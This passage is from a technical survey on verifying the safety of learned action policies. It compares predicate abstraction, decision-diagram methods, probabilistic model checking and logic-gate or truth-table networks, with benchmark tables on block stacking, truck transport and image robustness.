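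The experiments covered 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, under limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and driving a truck that carries packages over a bridge. The better of the two refinement methods proved 14 policies safe, found six unsafe and left seven undecided. Proofs took much longer on larger problems. One proof for four blocks took 9 seconds, and the only proof for eight blocks took eight hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, but it found some unsafe paths faster.

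### Imitating networks with trees

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to tree ensembles that they had trained to imitate neural networks. They replaced the network solver with Veritas, a tool for analysing tree ensembles.

Veritas accepts only boxes as input regions, but the questions involve conditions such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues handled these conditions by adding trees to the ensemble. Each added tree subtracts a large penalty from the score of the action in question if the state violates the condition, so that action can score highest only in states that satisfy it.

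Verification with Veritas was at least ten times faster than with two general-purpose solvers, except on the smallest block-stacking tasks. The tree ensembles were also much faster to verify than their neural teachers, often by orders of magnitude, and most chose the same action as the teacher in nearly every test state. The comparison with nuXmv was closer than it was for networks. Predicate abstraction did better on block stacking and mostly on the truck task, but some nuXmv methods were faster on other tasks when the policy could choose only among possible actions. Jain and colleagues did not run the plain BDD search that nuXmv inherits from NuSMV, so their results do not show how an off-the-shelf diagram method would have performed.

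A proof about a tree ensemble trained to imitate a neural policy does not apply to the policy itself. In a robot navigation task, one neural policy steered the robot into a wall, while the tree ensembles trained on it steered away at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this difference a coincidence of the training. The ensembles could equally have hit a wall that the neural policy avoided.

### Diagrams against predicate abstraction

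Schubert and Höller ran their methods on 30 of these tree-ensemble policies, using one processor thread and the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. Some were random forests, whose trees are trained separately, and the others were boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In the block-stacking tasks, moving a block can fail, which raises that block's cost counter. A state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. A "cost-aware" policy reads at least some of the counters.

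The table gives the total time in seconds for ten of the policies. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory. The column for boxes gives the fastest of six variants, and the next column gives the version with index numbers.

| Task and policy | Trees, maximum depth | Boxes | ADD, whole policy first | ADD, frontier only | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, boosted, cost-aware | 20, 8 | – | – | 138 | 3,153 |
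| 6 blocks, forest, cost-aware | 10, 10 | 430 | – | 12 | 2,118 |
| 6 blocks, boosted, ignores costs | 20, 8 | 475 | – | 8 | 58 |
| 8 blocks, forest, cost-aware | 5, 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | – |
| 8 blocks, boosted, ignores costs | 30, 8 | – | – | 1,459 | 12,140 |
| 8 blocks, forest, ignores costs | 30, 15 | 4,339 | – | – | – |
| 8 blocks, boosted, cost-aware | 20, 8 | – | – | – | – |
| Truck, boosted (unsafe) | 10, 4 | 3 | 17 | 2 | 1,075 |
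| Truck, forest | 20, 15 | 3,472 | – | – | – |
| Aircraft-parts storage, forest | 20, 6 | – | – | 4 | 26 |

The incremental method was 23 times faster than predicate abstraction on the first policy and about 180 times faster on the second. Of the 30 policies, the incremental method solved 27, predicate abstraction solved 26, the box method solved 25, and the ADD method that builds the whole policy first solved 20. On the easiest tasks, with four blocks, every method finished within seven seconds.

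Computing the policy regions usually took most of the time. For the second policy in the table, the search needed 80 iterations, so the incremental method rebuilt the policy about 80 times. It still finished in 12 seconds, whereas a single build of the complete ADD exceeded the limits. The policy is evidently much simpler on the states it reaches than on the whole state space.

Three of the forests had a maximum tree depth of 15. Every method solved the one with five trees, but only the box method solved those with 20 and 30, probably because the sum of so many deep trees takes a huge number of different values, which an ADD has to store even on a limited frontier. Early stopping cut the time on the truck task from 8,419 to 3,472 seconds but didn't help on the eight-block task.

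No method determined whether the boosted, cost-aware policy for eight blocks is safe. The incremental search established that no unsafe path has 28 steps or fewer, but the other eight-block policies needed between 38 and 79 iterations, so the search may have been far from finished.

Predicate abstraction solved none of the policies on which every diagram method failed, but it also works with real-valued variables and neural networks. Only one of the 30 policies in the benchmark is known to be unsafe, because Jain and colleagues had discarded policies that failed in simulation. The results are therefore mainly about proving safety, and they give little idea of which method finds rare failures faster.

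### How many states were there to enumerate?

In Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 tests, explicit enumeration verified the Racetrack policies in under a second but ran out of its 4 GB of memory on everything else. For some of those other policies, the limit came from the way the states were stored, so enumeration might still work with a different storage method.

Some policies for block stacking ignore costs, and so does the safety condition. A program checking these policies can therefore leave the counters out and allow any move to fail at any time. This can only add behaviour, so a proof of safety remains valid. Eight blocks can form 394,353 different sets of stacks, or fewer than 700,000 states if the model also records a block held in the air. A program that visits a million states per second would visit them all in less than a second. Schubert and Höller's fastest methods took 24 minutes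 and 72 minutes on the two eight-block policies of this kind.

The 2022 results support this shortcut. Using predicates that distinguished everything except the costs, Vinzent and colleagues proved that their eight-block networks that ignored costs were safe from every starting state. On the sliding-tile puzzle, the same choice of predicates proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe. The puzzle has only 362,880 arrangements, yet the automated 2023 version took more than 11 hours for each of its two proofs on it.

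Cost-aware policies are a better case for diagrams, because the counters multiply the number of states. If each counter had ten values, six blocks would give about 4 billion states. Storing one bit per state would take 0.5 GB, and a pass over all the states at a million per second would take a little over an hour, compared with 12 and 138 seconds for the incremental method. Eight blocks would give 4 × 10^13 states, and the pass would take more than a year. Schubert and Höller verified one such policy in eight seconds. However, that policy has only five trees of depth six or less, and if those trees test few of the counters, a program could leave out the rest and enumerate the states here too.

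### From trees to networks

Decision trees of this kind suit BDDs unusually well because each test compares one variable with a constant, so its diagram needs at most one node per bit of that variable. A neuron, by contrast, combines all its inputs before producing an output, and a layer contains many neurons. The results for tree ensembles therefore cannot be used to predict how large the diagrams for a network's policy regions would be.

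No published study appears to have used BDDs to check a neural or binarised policy in closed loop, though the parts exist separately. Zhang and colleagues compile a BNN over a given input region into one diagram per output class. If the region were the current frontier instead of a Hamming ball, and the classes were actions, these diagrams would be the policy regions that Schubert and Höller's search needs. But a frontier can be much less regular than a ball, and the program would have to recompile the network at every step. With 100 first-layer neurons, Zhang and colleagues' program often needed many minutes for one ball of radius 4, so 80 steps could take most of a day.

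The closest work on binarised policies checks single decisions. *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification* (2022) trains binarised networks by reinforcement learning and checks them with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over whole and real numbers under linear conditions. This method verified about 78% of the chosen properties for one binarised network, while a different verifier finished none for a conventional network within the time limit.

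Another option is to convert the network exactly into a decision tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does this for controllers and then checks, without BDDs, whether the closed loop reaches its goal within a fixed number of steps. Exact conversion avoids the differences in behaviour that can arise between a network and an imitation of it. But a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) generally changes its behaviour along slanted boundaries, so an exact tree has to test weighted sums of several variables. Schubert and Höller's encoder already accepts such conditions on integers, because the operators need them, but the resulting diagrams could be much larger than those for single-variable tests.

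### Engines that visit every state

For policies in a random environment, verification usually means computing the probability of failure, and the standard tools are probabilistic model checkers such as Storm and PRISM. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The program starts at the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and continues until it has covered every reachable state. Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain, a system with fixed probabilities and no choices left.

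The number of reachable states matters, but the network's size and architecture hardly do, because the program only queries the network. The table gives some of the results on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Environment | States in the full model | States under the policy | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Crazy Climber, an Atari game | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 s | under 1 s |
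| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

Fixing the policy removed most of the states in the taxi task but hardly any in collision avoidance. It still helped there, because it cut the transitions on the 10 × 10 grid from 119 million to 29 million, and Storm had run out of memory on the full model. Building the chain was slow, at about 320 states per second, so the limits in this table reflect the implementation more than enumeration in general.

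In the collision task, a diagram would store the reachable states compactly but might not do the same for the verification results. The agent and two obstacles can each occupy any of 100 cells. This gives a million combinations of positions, exactly the number of states in the table, so the policy reaches all of them. A BDD for that set only has to check that six coordinates lie between 0 and 9, which takes 18 nodes. But Gross and colleagues computed the expected time until a collision, which can differ from one state to the next. An ADD of those times could need nearly as many end nodes as there are states.

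Later work extends this approach without changing how it covers the states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies it to policies that choose their actions at random, provided that states and actions are discrete and the policy has no memory. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a model of hospital treatment, removing one patient feature at a time and verifying the policy again to measure how much that feature contributes to the probability of survival.

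Other methods group the states before they compute probabilities. *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022) builds an abstraction with a range of probabilities for each step and solves it with an extension of PRISM. If the ranges are too wide to be useful, the program splits the groups and tries again. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) extended their own method in a similar way in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, and obtained useful upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure. They report that leading probabilistic model checkers "barely solve anything" when the same neural policies are translated directly into their input languages.

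That failure does not show whether diagrams or explicit lists of states work better for learned policies, because a direct translation makes the model checker analyze every neuron, while COOL-MC only runs the network. No published experiment appears to compare a diagram-based engine with an explicit one on the same learned policy. A first comparison could conveniently use the tree ensembles of Jain and colleagues, with the irrelevant cost counters removed and the visited states stored as single bits.

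## Networks trained to have regular structure

Tree ensembles are well suited to binary decision diagrams because each of their tests uses only one variable. Designers can build similar restrictions into a neural network before training, but this usually reduces its accuracy. That loss is avoidable if ordinary training already produces functions with small diagrams.

### Regularity in trained weights

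Large layers in a BNN commonly contain copies of the same filter simply because few different filters are possible. Courbariaux and colleagues point out that a k by k filter with weights of ±1 has only 2^(k²) possible versions, or 512 for a 3 by 3 filter.

In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) looked for regularity that training itself creates. They trained BNNs on 10 by 10 images of digits, 200 times for each of five network sizes, and divided the weight matrices into 4 by 4 blocks. To measure complexity, they estimated the length of the shortest program that prints each distinct block and summed these estimates, plus a small amount for repeats. This measure fell as the training loss fell, and the correlation between the two was 0.90 to 0.92 for hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons.

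The correlation was still 0.72 to 0.77 when the same network had to memorise random inputs with random labels, which means that much of the effect doesn't depend on structure in the data. The correlations also don't measure how far the complexity fell, because every curve was rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A bigger problem here is that the measure describes the weights, not the function. Reordering the hidden neurons changes the blocks but not the function. The weights and thresholds of the small network that computes the hidden weighted bit function follow a very simple pattern, yet its decision diagram is exponentially large in every variable order. A direct test would compile one network into a diagram at several points in its training and count the diagram's nodes each time. Sakabe and colleagues did not run this test, and the studies of simplicity bias described next do not include it.

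### The bias towards simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random weights for a network up to 10^10 times and recorded the function that each sample produced. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. Some functions appeared many times, although there are 2^128 possible functions and none would be expected to appear twice if all were equally likely. According to their fitted curve, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all samples.

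The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning that their truth tables, written as strings of bits, contain many repeated patterns. They also tended to have short Boolean expressions and outputs that rarely change when one input changes. However, seven inputs are too few to show much about diagrams, because no function of seven variables needs more than 45 nodes.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for a single neuron with n binary inputs, random real weights and a threshold of zero. The number of input combinations on which the neuron outputs 1, called t, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1. With seven inputs, that range is 0 to 127, whereas t for a random Boolean function is nearly always between 47 and 81. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights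 and shows that each of the 2^n ways to choose their signs gives a different t.

Lopsided functions are simple because one can describe them by listing the inputs in the smaller class. Mingard and colleagues use this to bound the length of the shortest formula, and it also limits the diagram to n nodes for each listed input. The bound is useful only if the list is short. For a neuron with 64 inputs, the chance that the smaller class has fewer than a million members is about one in ten trillion, and in half of all such neurons the smaller class contains more than a quarter of the input space.

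The theorem also fails for weights of ±1, because different sign choices can give the same t. For example, with two input variables, the weights (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) each produce a 1 on exactly one input assignment.

Both studies concern random weights, so applying their results to trained networks requires assuming that training finds functions roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce them. Valle Pérez and colleagues present some evidence for this. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a later review, notes that the bias breaks down for some unusual settings and activation functions. It may also break down for BNNs, because their step activations are unusual.

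### How a simple function can have a large diagram

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their complexity measures agreed only roughly. Diagram size is another measure, and the rule for counting nodes shows which regularity it reflects. *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification* (2022) states this rule in terms of the truth table, which is repeatedly cut in half. Each distinct piece whose two halves differ, including the full table, corresponds to one node. The neuron with inputs A, B and C has the truth table 00101011, read from top to bottom. Its halves are 0010 and 1011, and its quarters are 00, 10, 10 and 11. The distinct pieces whose halves differ are the full string, 0010, 1011 and 10, so the neuron's diagram has four nodes.

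A diagram therefore gains from repetition only when the repeated pieces line up with these cuts, whereas Lempel-Ziv compression can also exploit a pattern that recurs at a shifted position. The length of a formula does not depend on variable order, so the condition "every pair contains at least one 1" has a short formula even though a bad variable order makes its diagram very large.

A very sensitive function can also have a small diagram. The parity function is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Changing any single input changes its output, so it is as sensitive as a function can be, but its diagram for 64 inputs has only 127 nodes. A bias towards insensitive functions is therefore not a bias towards small diagrams, and this research does not justify relying on ordinary training to produce them.

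### Building blocks with small diagrams

The simplest restriction is to let each neuron read only a few bits. *LogicNets* (2020) relies on the fact that a neuron with X input bits is equivalent to a truth table with 2^X rows, however complicated its arithmetic is. If X is small, a program can compute the neuron's output for every row and then discard the weights. The following limits on a single block's diagram come from the level-by-level count used earlier for 13 variables.

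| Building block | Largest possible diagram |
|---|---|
| Logic gate with 2 inputs | 3 nodes |
| Table with 6 inputs | 29 nodes |
| Table with 9 inputs | 141 nodes |
| Table with 16 inputs | 8,445 nodes |
| AND or OR of k literals | k nodes |
| BNN neuron with 64 inputs | 1,056 nodes |

A network made of small blocks can still have a large diagram, since any circuit can be built from two-input gates, even a multiplier, whose diagram is large. The network's diagram also has to record the blocks' partial results when only some of the inputs are known.

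Formulas can keep the diagram smaller than counts do because it has less to track for each neuron. Partway through the inputs, an AND has either already failed or not, whereas a BNN neuron can be at any of dozens of counts. If the first layer has ten neurons that are ANDs or ORs, each level of the diagram has at most 2^10 nodes, whatever the later layers do. For 64 inputs, the limit for the whole diagram is about 56,000 nodes, compared with 8 × 10^13 for ten counting neurons. But the limit doubles with each additional formula, so it is useless for a layer of 128 formulas unless most of them depend on separate parts of the input.

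The wiring therefore matters as much as the type of neuron. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train networks made only of two-input gates. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of smooth versions of all 16 two-input Boolean functions. For example, "x and y" becomes the product xy. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight. The original method chooses each gate's inputs at random and never changes them. This wiring resembles the random two-variable clauses of de Colnet and colleagues, which almost always have exponentially large diagrams if there are enough of them. Their theorem does not apply directly, because trained gates are not all ORs and later layers may ignore many of them, but random wiring is still the least promising choice for keeping a diagram small.

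Local wiring is better for decision diagrams, because a diagram that reads the image in order mainly has to keep track of the windows it has only partly read. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) uses small trees of gates as filters, each reading randomly chosen bits from one window of the image. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces each tree with a single gate whose two input bits are learned.

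According to *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026), one widens such a network by adding filters in parallel. For a single layer of filters followed by a count, this enlarges the diagram far less than adding layers does. Colour photographs are out of reach either way. With 3 by 3 filters on a 32 by 32 image, the unfinished windows cover 66 pixels, or 198 bits even at one bit per colour. The general limit is then 2^198 nodes, which is too large to guarantee a diagram of manageable size.

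Designers can also train a BDD directly instead of a network, which lets them control its size from the start. Wang and colleagues list several methods for doing this. Some use exact solvers to find a BDD that fits the data, and one from 2025 adjusts a continuous description of a BDD, then extracts a discrete BDD from it.

### Formula networks as policies

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explicit formulas make policies easier to verify. Its networks first turn the state into true-or-false features. The next layer has 128, 256 or 512 neurons. Half of them compute an AND and half an OR of features that training selects. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the formulas that are true, and the policy takes the possible action with the highest score.

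The researchers trained these networks to imitate conventional neural policies on 26 planning benchmarks, including block stacking, transport and the storage of aircraft parts. All but three benchmarks have at least 10^8 states, and the largest has at least 10^45. Some networks learned only which action the conventional policy chose (classification), while others learned the numerical value it gave every action (regression).

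The experiments used two kinds of features. One kind has a separate feature for every value of every variable. The other uses conditions that appear in the model of the environment, such as "x = y + 1" in the rule for when an action is possible. The table shows the results under limits of 24 hours and 16 GB.

| Policy | Literals per formula | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that fail | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unfinished |
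|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | – | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Classification, one feature per value | 47 | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Classification, features from the model | 6 | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Regression, one feature per value | 65 | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Regression, features from the model | 8 | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The checker finished on five teacher networks, compared with 12 formula networks trained by classification and 16 trained by regression. The largest speed-up was from 22,528 seconds to 43. Putrich and colleagues report that taking features from the model shortened the formulas about fivefold, although the averages in the table imply nearly eightfold. The shorter formulas also reduced the number of unfinished cases by five for classification and 11 for regression.

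Most of the formula networks that the checker finished were unsafe. This result is correct and useful but often easy to get, since simulation alone had found failures in 18 of the 21 teachers that the checker could not finish. The four regression networks that the checker proved safe are stronger evidence. One of them, for the transport task, imitates an unsafe teacher.

The comparison also favours the formula networks in two ways. For each benchmark, Putrich and colleagues trained several formula networks with different widths and learning rates and reported the one with the best verification result, but they used only one teacher. They also verified the teachers with Marabou and the formula networks with the general-purpose solver Z3, so part of the difference in speed may come from the solvers.

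The experiment's checker was the predicate abstraction of Vinzent and colleagues, which used an SMT solver to answer its queries and no decision diagrams. The result supports the use of regular structure in general, but does not show that BDDs would benefit from it. They may benefit, because an AND neuron in a formula network, like a path through a decision tree, is an AND of conditions that contributes a score to each action. Schubert and Höller's method of adding up scores in algebraic decision diagrams should therefore work on formula networks with few changes. The same risk would remain, since hundreds of formulas with real-valued weights can produce a huge number of different totals.

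Putrich and colleagues call enumeration infeasible on these benchmarks. This is clearly true of most of them, but the three storage tasks have lower bounds of only 10^4 to 10^6 states. If the actual state counts are close to those bounds, a program could visit every state in about a second.

### Logic-gate and truth-table networks under a SAT solver

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, checked fairness in logic-gate networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The networks used tables of personal data to predict things such as whether someone has a high income. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the class with the most 1s wins. The network's confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s. The fairness property requires that changing only a person's gender or ethnicity never changes a prediction whose confidence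 exceeds a given threshold. Kresse, Yu and colleagues encoded two copies of the network in a formula, gave it to the SAT solver Kissat, and searched for the lowest threshold at which the property holds.

The search finished within eight hours for every network on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, it generally failed above 100 gates per layer. Enlarging the output layer made verification much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect. A diagram would probably be sensitive to the output layer's size too, because it has to track the number of 1s in each class.

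Diagrams have an advantage on this kind of question. If gender is a single bit, a program can set it to 0 and to 1 in one finished diagram and compare the results, without a second copy of the network. But Kresse and colleagues did not compile their networks, and enumeration may be simpler. Their income dataset has three numerical features with at most 20 levels each and four categorical features. Even if each categorical feature had ten values, there would be at most 80 million possible inputs. Logic gates also make enumeration faster, because a processor can evaluate a gate on 64 inputs with one instruction. At three billion instructions per second, a single core could run a network of 900 gates on around 200 million inputs per second.

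Truth-table networks have been verified on images, which have too many possible inputs to enumerate. In *Truth Table Net* (2024), Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues build filters that use real-valued weights internally but read at most 16 bits and output one. After training, a program runs each filter on all of its possible inputs, at most 65,536, and translates the resulting truth table into clauses. The accompanying table compares their networks, which use nine-bit filters and a standard solver, with EEV, Jia and Rinard's system, which relies on sparse training and a custom solver.

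| Task and largest change per pixel | Truth tables: verified accuracy | Truth tables: average time | EEV: verified accuracy | EEV: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12% | 0.012 s | 91.68% | 0.11 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.24% | 0.065 s | 77.59% | 0.12 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32.32% | 0.06 s | 30.49% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.08% | 0.04 s | 22.55% | 0.18 s |

The truth-table networks were faster to verify in every case, and more accurate when the permitted changes were small. As with EEV, each verification gives a yes-or-no answer about the region around a single image. The results show that small filters help a SAT solver. The table of block sizes suggests that they would also help a diagram, but Benamira and colleagues did not test that.

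### What the structure costs

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. On the tabular data, Kresse and colleagues' networks were mostly as accurate as the conventional networks in earlier verification work. On CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy is large. The figures below come from Wang and colleagues and from Benamira and colleagues, who count operations slightly differently.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Logic operations |
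|---|---|---|
| Logic gates with random wiring | 62.57% | 780,000 |
| Logic gates, filters made of trees | 71.37% | 3.66 million |
| Logic gates, single-gate filters with learned wiring | 72.09% | 1.09 million |
| Truth tables with 12 inputs | 70.75% | 189 million |
| Truth tables with 12 inputs after a real-valued first layer | 84.63% | 1.2 billion |
| A BNN | 91.00% | 87.4 billion |

Learned wiring is the most encouraging result, because it outperforms random wiring and trees while keeping the circuit small. The truth-table network with 84.63% accuracy gets part of that accuracy from an ordinary first layer, which a Boolean check of the filters does not cover.

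Performance can drop much less on control tasks. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained policies made of two layers of 1,024 six-input tables for five simulated robots. On four of the robots, the policies earned about as much reward as conventional networks. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the median reward fell from 11,500 to 7,500. These policies read each sensor only through 63 fixed thresholds, so a diagram could cover every possible reading without further rounding. But the robots' movements are continuous, so a closed-loop check would still need a discrete model of the physics.

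Formula networks trained by classification reached the goal nearly as often as their teachers, but the checker proved only one of them safe. Regression produced four safe policies, but average performance was much worse.

Structure also requires training a new network, so the proof concerns a different network from the one somebody wanted to verify. The usual solution is to deploy the structured network, which works if the network that runs is the one that was verified. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) extracts rules that are exactly equivalent to the trained truth-table network, so a proof about the rules also holds for the network. In a logic-gate network, the final choice of one function per gate changes the behaviour and usually lowers the accuracy, so both the accuracy test and the proof have to use the network after that step.

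Training a network to have regular structure does not help an auditor assess a network already in use. The auditor could verify a structured imitation of that network, but the proof would not cover the original. The same is true of tree ensembles that imitate neural policies. The auditor can still test whether any failures found in the imitation also occur in the original.
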